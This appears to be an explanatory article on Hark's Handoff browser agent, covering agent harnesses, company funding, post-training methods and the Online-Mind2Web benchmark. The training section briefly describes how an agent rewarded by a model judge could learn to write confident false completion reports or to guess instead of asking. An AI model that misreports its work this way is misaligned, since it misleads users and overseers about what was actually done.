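# Hark Handoff: the browser agent previewed in August 2026 and its Online-Mind2Web score

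## What Hark announced, and what a browser agent is

On August 5, 2026, the AI company Hark announced its first product, Handoff, and invited people to sign up for later access. Handoff is a browser agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling much as a person would. Hark (2026) advertised it for tasks such as ordering dinner on DoorDash or Uber Eats, comparing and booking flights on United, Delta and American, and finding and messaging job candidates on LinkedIn. The company called the August announcement a research preview, meaning that it published results and methods but did not yet open the system to the public. Hark opened Handoff to the public in October as part of an assistant called Hark Pro, as Wong reported in *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (2026).

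At the August launch, Hark claimed that Handoff scored 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems) made up of errands on live websites. Hark called this the highest score ever recorded on the benchmark, and according to VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*, it put Handoff ahead of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hark also claimed that Handoff was faster than those models, cost less than a tenth as much per token (a small unit of text or image data that a model reads or writes, and by which developers charge), and could work out how to use websites it had never encountered.

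### Agents, models and harnesses

An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from the user and acts on it in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A chatbot asked about flights to Denver, by contrast, replies with text, and the person still has to buy the ticket. Browser agents work inside a web browser. They are a type of computer-use agent, a wider class that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard and so can also work in a spreadsheet or a file manager. Hark calls Handoff a computer-use agent, though every task listed in its press release takes place on a website.

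The language model in such a system takes in text and images and produces an output, but it cannot click on anything itself. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into action. For example, if a user asks for a table for four on Friday evening, the harness opens the restaurant's booking page and passes the contents to the model. The model outputs an action, such as a click on the date field. The harness performs the click, which opens a calendar, and passes the changed page back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output reports a confirmed booking or the harness ends the run for another reason, such as a limit on the number of steps.

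Small errors add up over many steps. An agent that chose the right action 99% of the time and could never repair a mistake would finish a 20-step errand correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Real agents can often undo a wrong click, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it explains how an agent can handle almost any single page and still be unreliable at whole errands.

According to VentureBeat, Handoff's browser runs on a dedicated virtual computer rather than the user's own machine. This computer is simulated in software on a company's servers and has its own file system. Users can connect their existing accounts to it, so an order goes through their own account with the shop.

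### Web pages in place of APIs

A program can use a service more directly through an API, or application programming interface, than by clicking through its web pages. A travel app with access to an airline's API sends a route and a date and gets back a list of fares in a fixed format. The app doesn't have to open a calendar or dismiss a pop-up, and the format stays the same when the airline redesigns its site.

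Most consumer sites, however, offer no such API to outsiders. A retailer may run one for its own phone app or for approved partners, but not one that somebody else's assistant can use to place an order. Mehta's *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* names Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn among the sites that, according to Hark, have no official API but that Handoff can still navigate. Each of these businesses has to keep its website working for its customers, so a program that can use the pages can reach services that no developer has connected to it in advance.

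The drawback of this reach is that the agent has to cope with whatever is on the page. Designers lay out shopping sites for people, and they can move a button without notice. API owners also usually set terms under which they let other programs in. The agent's developer has no such agreement with the owners of the web pages it visits, and some owners object to the visits.

How much users gain depends on the errand. Abidur Chowdhury, Hark's head of design, gave Wong the example of looking for a nearby dentist who accepts the user's insurance, has good reviews, offers a particular treatment and has a free appointment before work. No single site has all of this information, so the user has to open and check ten or so. An agent could open several browsers, go through the sites and return a short list. Wong found this more persuasive than a fast-food order, which he thought he could have placed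 faster himself. Chowdhury replied that the user can do something else in the meantime, which is a fair point provided that the user does not have to watch the agent or redo its work.

To explain why it began with the web, Hark cites internal research that found 74.9% of all computer use occurs in a browser. Hark does not say in the press release whose computers it studied, or whether the share refers to hours, sessions or something else. A high share is plausible, since email, banking, shopping and much office work now happen in browser tabs, but outsiders cannot check such a precise figure from the announcement. The figure also doesn't measure how much computer use people would want to delegate, because it includes activities such as reading the news and watching films, which don't require an agent.

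Other companies had built browser agents before Hark. Two days before the Handoff announcement, Google gave its assistant, Gemini Spark, the ability to browse in Chrome. Bonk reported in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* (2026) that it can use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords to run errands on the web. OpenAI and Anthropic were also working on computer-use agents, and Mehta lists four venture-backed startups in browser automation: Browser Use, Polar, Strawberry and Aside. He thought Handoff's premise was much like that of the many browser agents before it. Handoff therefore had to stand out by how well, how fast and how cheaply it did the work. Its launch video gave little evidence of how well it worked. The video showed Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, asking for a bouquet with certain flowers and some left to the florist's choice, but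 Mehta noted that it showed only part of the process.

### Hark's founder, staff and plans

Adcock had started several companies before Hark, none of them in consumer software of this kind. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* describes them. He co-founded Vettery, an online recruiting marketplace, which the staffing group Adecco bought for $100 million. He then founded Archer Aviation, which makes electric aircraft and went public in 2021, and Figure, which develops humanoid robots. Another of his companies, Cover, works on detecting weapons in schools. He remains chief executive of Figure, which is separate from Hark and which investors valued at $39 billion in 2025, according to Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026).

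He set up Hark in late 2025. The company first drew attention in January 2026, when a memo leaked and a designer left Apple to join it. 9to5Mac's *Mystery AI lab that poached iPhone Air designer revealed* (2026) relayed both stories from other outlets. In the memo, which The Information had seen, Hark said it aimed to build "human-centric" AI that would think proactively and "care deeply about people". Hark also put Adcock's own investment at $100 million and said that its first cluster of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, had just started running. Hark did not mention the $100 million in its public launch statement on March 24, but Observer gave the same figure that day and said that Adcock was then the company's only funder.

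Chowdhury presented the iPhone Air at Apple's event in September 2025 and left the company about two months later. Hark's launch statement introduced him as the lead designer for the iPhone. Observer describes him more modestly, as an industrial designer who spent seven years at Apple and worked on iPhone and Mac products. He leads design at Hark and says he wants to do for AI what the graphical interface did for the personal computer. He told Wong that today's chatbots, in which a person types a line and waits for a reply, resemble the command-line terminals that came before windows and the mouse.

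By its March launch, Hark had more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers. Observer reports that they included five senior AI researchers from Meta's Superintelligence Lab and, on the hardware side, two longtime Apple employees, and that Hark expected to reach 100 people by midyear. The company had also arranged for thousands of Nvidia B200 processors to come online in April.

All this served a plan much broader than a browser agent. Hark intends to build AI models, software, hardware and interfaces together as a single platform, on the theory that an assistant works best when one company designs every layer. It planned to release the models first, in the summer of 2026, and the devices soon after. Curry reported in *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices with New Venture* (2026) that Adcock spoke of "a family of AI devices" for the person and for the home but did not say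 what they would look like. Hark was still not ready to discuss them when Wong spoke to Chowdhury in October. Other startups have fared badly with such products, and The Next Web cites Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 as warnings.

In its March statement, Hark wrote at length about speech, vision, memory and anticipating what people need, but it did not mention web browsing there or in its funding announcement two months later. Yet in August it said it had spent "the better part of a year" on the abilities behind Handoff. The company began in late 2025, so that is nearly its whole existence. Most likely, Hark counted browsing among the "agentic systems" it referred to in both statements and chose to show it first. An assistant that anticipates a person's needs is of limited use if it cannot act on them, and Adcock made a similar point at the launch when he said that nobody would hire an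 assistant who could not use a computer.

### The Series A round

On May 21, 2026, Hark announced that it had raised over $700 million in a Series A round, usually a young company's first big sale of shares to venture capital firms. The round valued Hark at $6 billion "post-money" (including the new money), so the investors received roughly 12% of the company. The Next Web pointed out that Hark had not yet shipped a product. SiliconANGLE's *Hark raises $700M+ to build ‘personalized intelligence’ devices* (2026) gives the earlier funding as the $100 million from Adcock, so Hark had raised about $800 million by the summer.

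Parkway Venture Capital led the round. Nvidia invested directly, and three other chipmakers invested through their investment arms, AMD Ventures, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures. The other investors included Salesforce Ventures, Brookfield, ARK Invest and Greycroft. Intel Capital also carries Hark's announcement on its website.

Nvidia both owns shares in Hark and supplies the processors Hark uses to train its models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already provided a supportive quote for the March launch statement. The Next Web saw a practical advantage in having both Nvidia and AMD as investors, since AI hardware companies often struggled to get enough chips in 2026. The investment is weaker evidence of the quality of Handoff, which Hark had not shown publicly when the round closed.

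Hark had also not yet reached the first stage of its own plan when it announced Handoff. The company told Mehta that this release used a post-trained model, which is an existing model that a developer has trained further for particular skills. It said it would begin pre-training, the much larger job of building a model from scratch, later in the year. Hark said it chose this order because working on a post-trained model first would let it refine its data, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly.

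## How Handoff carries out a task

According to Wong, a user starts Handoff by typing a request into an ordinary text box. The agent then clicks buttons and fills in forms in the browser on its virtual computer, according to Hark's August press release.

The press release leaves out most of what happens between the request and the result. Other developers have published the instructions they give their models and the actions they allow. These are a reasonable guide to the missing steps because nearly all browser agents work by repeatedly observing a page and acting on it, though Handoff may differ in detail.

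### What the model receives and what it can do

At each turn of the loop, the harness must give the model a description of the page. The simplest is a screenshot, which the web agent in *MolmoWeb* (2026) uses. Its model receives an image of the visible part of the page, the user's instruction and a list of its past actions. It then writes a brief reason for its choice, which the developers call a thought, followed by the next action.

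The harness can also give the model the page's structure, a list of its buttons, links, text boxes and other elements. The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can read this structure and refer to each element by a label, so the model can specify a click on element 14, for example, without working out its position on the screen. The harness renews the labels whenever the page changes, because element 14 may be a different button on the new page.

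A page's structure and a screenshot of it each provide information the other lacks. On a florist's site, the structure gives the exact price and the wording on every button, including those further down the page. But it may give only a file name for the photograph of the bouquet, and may not make clear that a pop-up is covering the checkout button. A screenshot shows the photograph and the pop-up, but the model has to read small print from an image and scroll to see the rest of the page.

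When the model picks a point on the screen, the harness must convert it into a click. *LLaDA-UI* (2026) describes an agent that also works from screenshots and uses a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the window's size. In a browser window 1,280 units wide and 800 high, the point (500, 500) becomes a click about 640 units from the left and 400 from the top. NorthCUA's agent uses the browser's own units, measured from the top left corner of the visible area, and its developers warn that these differ from positions in a resized image. If the harness halves the width of a screenshot to save tokens, a button 300 units from the left in the image is 600 units from the left in the browser. Without this conversion, the harness would click in the wrong place even if the model had found the right button.

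Agents choose from a short list of actions. They can usually click, type, scroll, go back and wait for a page to load, and some can also drag, hover or press keyboard shortcuts. Developers add options for parts of web pages that tend to cause trouble. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes an agent that takes one action per turn. Its typing action can first clear any text already in the box and can press Enter afterward. It also has a separate action for choosing from a dropdown list, and its instructions forbid opening such a list with a click, probably because browsers often draw these lists outside the page, where a screenshot of the page may not show them.

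### Ordering the bouquet

In the launch video, Adcock requested a bouquet with certain flowers and some of the florist's choice. The steps below reconstruct how Handoff might carry out that request, using an invented florist and roses and tulips as the named flowers. The video showed only part of the process, as Mehta noted, so only the request and the use of a virtual computer come from Hark.

Hark's servers start the virtual computer and open an empty browser window. The model receives the request and the blank page, and its first action is to open a florist's site or a search engine. The harness may check the address before the browser loads it, as NorthCUA's does. The florist's home page loads with a cookie notice across the middle. The model outputs a click on the button that closes the notice, the harness performs it, and the next screenshot shows the page without the notice.

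The model then types "roses and tulips" into the search box and presses Enter. It scrolls through the page of bouquets that loads and opens one that has both flowers. It picks a size and chooses a delivery date from a dropdown list. If that date is sold out, the next observation shows an error message, and the model has to pick another day or go back and try a different bouquet. Once the bouquet is in the basket, the model fills in the recipient's name, the address and a message for the card, one box at a time. It then reads through the order summary and reaches the payment page, 15 to 20 turns after starting the errand.

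The hardest part of this request is leaving the remaining flowers to the florist. Some shops sell a "florist's choice" bouquet, but it may not guarantee the roses and tulips. Others have a box for special instructions, where the model could write that the florist should choose the rest. Another shop might offer neither and ask the customer to pick every stem. An agent that chose lilies itself could complete the form, but the order would be wrong because Adcock left that choice to the florist. The agent should instead try another shop or ask the user.

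Browser agents need a way to ask the user questions. The agent in *LLaDA-UI* has an action called "CallUser" that lets it request information or hand control to the user. Its developers have to balance asking too often against asking too rarely. A person who says "some of the florist's choice" is trying to avoid questions about flowers and would be annoyed to get them, but would probably want to be asked before the agent spent twice the usual price or sent the bouquet a day late.

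The loop normally ends when the model signals that it has finished. LLaDA-UI's agent does this with an action that marks the task complete and includes a closing report, while *Avenir-Web* has the model output either success or failure. The loop can also end if the user stops it or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. In the food order that Wong watched, Handoff worked for several minutes, then paused for Chowdhury to confirm the payment.

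A model can mistake a full basket for a completed order, or click "Place order" and report a purchase when the page shows that the shop has rejected the card. LLaDA-UI's developers guard against such false reports by telling the model to examine the current screenshot carefully, since "a summarized history can over-claim effects". The history records that the model clicked the button, but the model has to check the page to see whether the click worked.

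### What the file system and terminal are for

An agent could order flowers with only a browser. The rest of the virtual computer becomes useful when an errand involves files, or more information than the model can fit in its context. The agent can save a downloaded invoice or boarding pass in Handoff's file system, which can also hold files for upload, such as a CV for a job application or a photograph for an online listing.

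Files can also serve as notes. An agent such as MolmoWeb's sees only the current screenshot and a list of its past actions, so it can no longer see a fare that was on the screen ten steps ago. An agent comparing flights on three airlines' sites could write each fare to a file and read them all back at the end. Recruiting on LinkedIn, another task Hark advertises, would require a list of the people the agent has already messaged, so that nobody gets the same message twice.

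Virtual computers for agents often also include a terminal, a window that takes typed commands. An agent can use it to unpack a compressed folder, convert a document to the format a site requires, or run a few lines of code to sort 200 hotel prices. Doing the same work by clicking through a web page would take many more turns, each with another chance of a mistake. But mistakes in a terminal can do more damage, since one wrong command can delete a whole folder, which is one reason to put the terminal on a disposable machine.

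### Why long errands are hard

If an errand takes n steps and each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went, the chance that all succeed is p^n. The 82% estimate for a 20-step errand at 99% accuracy comes from this formula. The table gives the result for three levels of accuracy.

| Steps in the errand | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
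| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Over 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails at nearly one task in five, while one that is right 99.9% of the time fails at one in fifty. That difference would be hard to notice by watching the agents click through a few pages. Twenty steps is a realistic length for a purchase, and simpler tasks are shorter. *MolmoWeb* reports averages of 11.4 and 12.5 steps for two of its training collections, which together contain about 105,000 recorded runs. At 12 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would succeed 89% of the time.

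The formula can be extended to an agent that undoes some of its mistakes. Let r be the probability that the agent notices a wrong step and returns to where it was. It then faces the same step again with the same odds. The probability q that it eventually gets the step right is therefore

q = p + (1 − p) × r × q,

where the first term is success at the first attempt and the second is an error that the agent notices, undoes and tries again. Solving for q gives

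q = p / (1 − r(1 − p)).

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, q is about 0.999, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. Catching nine mistakes in ten therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many. Even an agent that catches only half of its mistakes would finish 90% of 20-step errands. The effect is larger for a less accurate agent. At 90% accuracy per step, catching nine mistakes in ten would raise the share of 20-step errands completed from 12% to 80%.

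Hark claims a score of 97.7%. An agent that could not correct itself would need to get 99.88% of its steps right to complete that share of 20-step tasks. An agent that recovers well could reach the same score with many more wrong clicks, though it would take somewhat longer.

Real errands differ from this simple model in several ways. An agent that misreads a calendar once is likely to misread it again, so its second attempt is less likely to succeed than the formula assumes. Mistakes can also be harder to notice than to avoid. If the agent enters the wrong house number in an address form, the site will accept it, and nothing on the following pages will look wrong.

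Some steps are hard or impossible to undo, so r is close to zero for them. The agent can empty a basket as often as it likes, but it may have to cancel a placed order by telephone, and it cannot take back a message that a job candidate has read. Trying again can also do harm. If a page is slow to respond after a click on "Place order", the next screenshot looks the same as the last, and an agent that clicks again may buy two bouquets. *LLaDA-UI* includes a rule against repeating an action that has had no visible effect, which would help in this case. A pause for the user's approval just before payment adds a second check before a step the agent may be unable to correct.

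When errors cluster on particular websites, the average completion rate is higher than p^n predicts. An agent that gets every step right on nine sites out of ten, and 90% of steps right on the tenth, has an overall step accuracy of 99%, the same as in the table. But it completes 91% of 20-step errands instead of 82%, because all its failures are on one site. The agent would be close to useless for someone who usually buys groceries from that site.

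### Where the browser runs

Handoff's loop could in principle run in any browser, but Hark runs it on its own servers. The Mac version, released at the end of October, also does its errands through a cloud computer, according to *Hark's free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands* (Vargas, 2026). Google's Gemini Spark can instead work in the user's own Chrome browser, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork has a browser built into its app.

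Signing in is easiest in the user's own browser. Websites recognize a returning customer by a cookie, a small file saved in the browser after a login. Gemini Spark can use the user's Chrome logins, so it can start an errand immediately. A new virtual computer has no cookies, so the user has to connect each account before the agent can use it. Some sites also send a code to the user's phone when a login comes from an unfamiliar machine, which interrupts the errand. A browser inside an assistant's app usually keeps its cookies separate from those of the everyday browser, so the user has to sign in again, though normally only once for each site and from a familiar internet connection.

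In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a cloud browser for its ChatGPT Work product. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, explains that OpenAI designed it to let the agent use sites that require a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model. One way to do this is for the user to type the password directly into the remote browser while the harness withholds that page from the model. The model still acts as the signed-in user after login, so hiding the password does not protect the account.

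Hark works on a remote computer, so it can open several browsers for a single request, as in Chowdhury's example of comparing dentists, without taking up space on the user's screen. It can also keep working after the user closes the laptop, unless the task needs an answer from the user. An agent in the user's own browser has to share that browser with the user. Hoeijmakers (2026) describes in *A cleaner way to let AI use my browser* how he used ChatGPT and Claude through Chrome extensions to fill in forms and test his company's platform. He found that they worked, "sometimes impressively", but he thought the setup was messy, because each extension had to be in the right browser profile alongside the rest of his work and each AI company needed its own way to access the browser. He hoped that a new interface for agents in Apple's Safari would make this tidier. A browser built into an app avoids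 some of the clutter but still needs the user's computer to be awake.

The remote computer also keeps the agent away from anything the user has not shared with it. The agent cannot reach the files on the user's laptop or a bank account open in another tab, and if it downloads a harmful file, the file is saved on a machine that Hark can discard. In the user's own browser, an agent that makes a mistake may be one click from the user's email, and the developer has to rely on permissions and warnings to keep it on task. An app with its own browser offers intermediate protection. Its separate cookies keep the agent out of the user's other accounts, but the app runs on the same machine as the user's files, and how well it isolates the agent from them depends on how the developer built it.

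This separation does not protect the accounts that the user connects. An agent with access to a DoorDash account can order the wrong meal from a server as easily as from a laptop. Using a remote computer also puts private information in the hands of the company that runs it, because that company's servers store the pages the agent opens, the files it saves and the cookies that keep it signed in. When Hark announced Handoff, it had not yet explained how it would protect this data. VentureBeat reported that Hark had promised more details for the public release.

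## How Handoff's model was trained

A language model has to be trained to pick the right action on a web page and to recover from a wrong one. Developers train models in three stages, pre-training, mid-training and post-training, and Hark used only post-training to build Handoff.

### The stages and where Hark stood

In pre-training, a developer trains a new model on a huge collection of text, often with images, until it is good at predicting each token from the tokens before it. The model learns a great deal this way, including what shops and booking forms usually look like, but it is trained only to continue documents. Given the sentence "Order me some tulips", it may produce another sentence like it.

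Mid-training continues this prediction on a smaller, more selective collection. Microsoft AI (2026) put more weight on science, mathematics and programming at this stage to prepare its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, for the reasoning practice that followed. By the end of mid-training, the model could take in about 256,000 tokens at once. The developer of a browser agent might instead choose screenshots, page code and records of people using computers. The longer context would also help the agent keep track of the many pages in a 50-step errand.

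Post-training turns the model produced by the first two stages into a system that carries out requests. After those stages, Microsoft AI's model had "broad predictive competence and knowledge", but these did not determine how it should behave or work through a long task. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* divides post-training into instruction tuning on examples of good responses, preference tuning on people's choices between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This kind of reinforcement learning suits browser agents well because a web errand often has a result that someone can check.

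Hark post-trained Handoff over about six months, first with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples) and then with reinforcement learning. By August 2026, Hark had also begun mid-training, and pre-training was still to come. Hark's press release gave a longer period, which probably includes time spent on hiring and infrastructure.

Hark was therefore working through the stages in reverse, although it had planned early on to build its own models from scratch. In March, it said that the Nvidia processors due in April would support both pre-training and post-training. Hark's reason for the reverse order was that it could improve its data and methods faster, which makes sense because post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training. A team can post-train an existing model, find out what went wrong and try again many times in the months that one large pre-training run might take. The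 team also learns which weaknesses post-training cannot fix. For instance, if the agent still misreads small print after a lot of practice, the developer can add more images of small print to the data for the earlier stages.

When Hark has its own base model, it can reuse its recordings, practice websites and scoring software. It cannot simply transfer the skills of Handoff's current model, which are stored in that model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The new model will need its own fine-tuning and practice, and may at first be worse than the one it replaces. Fine-tuning an existing model first also suited Hark's plan to release models in the summer, since it could hardly have pre-trained a competitive one by then.

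Six months is plausible for this kind of work. Thomson Reuters developed its Thomson models by mid-training and post-training existing models, which took three months from its first experiments, with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and no more than 368 Nvidia B200 processors. Hark had a somewhat larger staff, though many of them worked on hardware and design, and it had far more of the same processors on the way.

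### The undisclosed base model

Thomson Reuters says it started from Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, two open-weight models, whose published parameters others can download and modify. Hark had not specified Handoff's base model or training data as of August, according to VentureBeat, and does not appear to have named the model or given its size since then. Coverage of the October release of Hark Pro, such as Wong's report, described the interface and subscription prices but apparently gave no new details about training.

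Hark most likely started with an open-weight model, because a developer needs access to the parameters to train a model extensively. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but this usually gives the customer less control and would make it hard for Hark to undercut those companies on price. Either the base model already accepted images or Hark added that ability, since Mehta reports that Handoff uses both a website's structure and visual data to decide whether to click or type.

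Without the base model's name, Hark's results are harder to interpret. If the base model could already finish most web tasks, Hark's training may have added only the last few percentage points. If it could finish very few, Hark's methods account for most of the performance and might also work well with a different base model. The simplest way to find out would be to run the base model in Handoff's harness, without Hark's training, on the same tasks. The model's size matters too, because smaller models cost less to run, so a low price could come from a small base model as well as from efficient engineering.

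### Learning from recorded runs

Sharon Zhou, in a series of articles on post-training, explains supervised fine-tuning as learning by imitation. For a browser agent, the training examples come from trajectories, the step-by-step records of attempts at a task. Hark has published little about its own trajectories, so the examples described here come from other developers and may differ from what Hark used.

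Each training example for MolmoWeb, the screenshot-based agent from the research institute Ai2, pairs a task, a screenshot and the actions so far with the correct next step. For the task of finding the cheapest nonstop flight from Seattle to Tokyo, an example might contain that request, a screenshot with Seattle already filled in, and a history of three actions: opening Google Flights, clicking on a box and typing "Seattle". The correct output would be a short thought that the destination comes next, followed by a click on the box labelled "Where to?". Every step of a recorded run can provide an example like this, so MolmoWeb's two collections of runs contain well over a million examples.

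During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded actions more probable. The usual measure of error for one trajectory is

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | g, oₜ, hₜ),

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t, g is the user's request, oₜ is what the agent receives from the page and hₜ is the history so far. If the model gives the click on "Where to?" a probability of 0.6, that step adds about 0.51 to the error (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training repeats this adjustment over all the examples, and because the examples come from many different sites, the model can learn patterns that also apply to a site it has not encountered, such as where to look for a search box.

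People can record these trajectories by doing the tasks themselves, but this is slow and expensive. A developer can also generate them with a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Hark lists data distillation among the research areas in an advertisement for its mid-training team, but does not connect it with Handoff. In a third method, rejection fine-tuning, the developer has the agent itself attempt many tasks, then fine-tunes it only on the successful attempts. This can improve the agent without new recordings by people.

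A model trained by imitation learns little about recovering from mistakes. A person recording a flight search usually clicks on the right box, and a developer who keeps only clean runs removes most of the recordings that contain errors. The model then sees few of the pages that appear after a mistake, such as a calendar open on the wrong month or a basket with two bouquets instead of one. When it makes a mistake itself, it reaches a situation its training hardly covered, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Developers can add recordings of people correcting errors, but they have to guess in advance which errors the agent will make.

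### Practice with a reward

Reinforcement learning, as Zhou describes it, lets a model try things and tells it which attempts were better or worse. The agent attempts a task in a real or simulated browser and then receives a reward, for example 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. The training software then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

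One common version compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt i gets an "advantage",

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄,

where Rᵢ is its reward and R̄ is the average reward across the group. If the agent tries a flight search eight times and succeeds twice, the average is 0.25. The two successes get an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. An attempt that succeeds where most fail therefore has a larger effect than one that succeeds at an easy task. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

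This is a good reason to fine-tune first. An agent that completes a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so most of the practice would be wasted. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 30%, a group of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures 94% of the time. The developer also has to choose tasks of the right difficulty and replace them as the agent improves.

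A single reward at the end of a long task does not separate the good actions from the bad ones. If an agent gets 19 steps right and then chooses the wrong delivery date, the method makes all 20 actions less probable. This mostly averages out over many attempts, because only the good actions also appear in successful runs. Rewarding intermediate steps can reduce the number of attempts needed, but the developer then has to decide which steps count as progress, and may not reward a good route that they did not think of.

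Developers also need a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded. In a simulated shop, a program can check the database for an order with the right flowers, date and address. On a live site, developers can't check the shop's database and may have to rely on a language model to judge success from the trajectory. If that model accepts a confident closing report as proof of a purchase, the agent will learn to write confident reports. The agent may also learn to guess in cases where it should ask the user, if guessing finishes more tasks and the model misses the wrong guesses.

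An agent can't practice on live sites for some of the errands that Hark advertises. Thousands of attempts to order dinner on DoorDash would place thousands of real orders, and practice messages on LinkedIn would reach real job candidates. Microsoft faced this problem with its Fara1.5 browser models and built synthetic websites that imitate popular ones. On these, the agent can send the email or book the flight, while on the live web it would have to stop after searching. But an imitation is likely to be tidier than the original, so an agent that has practiced only on a copy of an airline's site may struggle with a new pop-up or a failed payment on the real one.

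Hark seems to use similar methods. In a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Post-training*, Hark seeks someone to build simulated environments for reinforcement learning, including computer-use environments, with rewards that a program can verify. But the job is mainly about coding agents, so the advertisement does not show that Hark trained Handoff on simulated shops or how Hark decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

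### Next actions and next tokens

According to Mehta, Hark also claims that while large language models predict the next token, its model can predict the next action, such as a click or a keyboard input at a specific place. Browser agents commonly predict actions by predicting tokens, so the claim doesn't necessarily describe a new kind of model.

MolmoWeb's agent, for instance, writes a click as the text "mouse_click(48.5, 50.2)". The model produces this text in several tokens, t₁ to tₖ. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the page and the tokens already written:

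P(action | page) = P(t₁ | page) × P(t₂ | page, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | page, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

As a simplified example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the word for a click, 0.97 to the right horizontal position and 0.96 to the right vertical position. The probability of the whole click is the product of these, about 0.92. Training that makes the correct tokens more probable therefore also makes the correct action more probable, so a model can predict tokens and actions at once. Microsoft describes Fara1.5 in nearly the same words that Hark uses for its own model, saying it predicts "the next single-step action", and Fara1.5 also writes out its thoughts.

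Hark compares Handoff's price with its rivals' prices per token, which suggests that Handoff works this way too, since that would be an odd unit for a model that did not use tokens. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could read pages as tokens and still produce its clicks by some other means.

The claim could refer to what Hark trained the model to predict. Pre-training usually counts errors on every token in a document, while fine-tuning an agent often counts only errors in the agent's own output and ignores the text of the page. Reinforcement learning moves even further from predicting page text, because it rewards the effects of actions on the page. Handoff would be a next-action model in this sense, as would most competing browser agents.

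Hark might instead have changed the form of the output, perhaps by adding a component that gives the position of a click directly as two numbers, or by removing the written thought before each action. Removing the thought would make the agent faster, although it might do worse on steps that need some reasoning. If a thought took 50 tokens and an action took 10, the model would write only a sixth as many tokens per step. Robotics may also have influenced the wording, since models for robots often turn camera images directly into movements. VentureBeat mentions that Hark trains its models on the robots of Adcock's other company, Figure.

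The change in training target is the more likely explanation, because Hark started from an existing model and most such models already write their output as tokens. A sample of Handoff's raw output would show whether Hark also changed the output format.

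## How Online-Mind2Web sets and scores its tasks

Hark's main evidence that Handoff works is its score of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web. Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, released this benchmark in spring 2025. At the time, they thought the scores developers were reporting for web agents were too high to reflect real use.

### Why the researchers built a new test

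In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how hard the tasks were in WebVoyager, the most widely used benchmark of agents on live websites. Some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on it. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and its creators used a language model to write many of the tasks. The researchers built a deliberately simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. It succeeded at 51 of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. An agent could therefore do fairly well on the benchmark without being able to set a filter or fill in a form.

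Some other benchmarks use stored copies of web pages, so an agent that takes an unexpected but sensible route reaches a page that nobody saved. Others use working replicas of websites, which take so much work to build that each benchmark has only a few.

Xue and colleagues ran six agents on their new test and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple academic agent from early 2024, which scored higher than three newer agents. The Google-only agent solved 22% of a sample of the new tasks.

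The researchers' budget probably explains some of these low scores. To limit costs, they stopped SeeAct and two other agents after 25 steps. They stopped Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50 and turned off its extended reasoning, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. But step limits do not explain why agents that scored well on WebVoyager did much worse here. Agents have since improved greatly, and Handoff is one of several with reported scores above 90%.

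### The 300 tasks

The researchers started with Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks that crowdworkers had written for real websites. They checked 650 tasks and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. They removed such tasks, ambiguous ones, and those on sites protected by CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block automated visitors. The final set covers 136 websites and has 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 that the researchers rewrote, 34 from the related benchmark Mind2Web-Live, and 75 new ones for popular sites.

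Xue and colleagues sorted the tasks into three levels by the number of steps a person needed to complete them. The table gives an example of each level, taken from Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*.

| Level | Steps a person needs | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 83 | Open the reviews of a beef sirloin recipe |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 | Find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County above a given salary |
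| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | Find the cheapest hotel, flight and car package for a family of three, with free breakfast and a spa |

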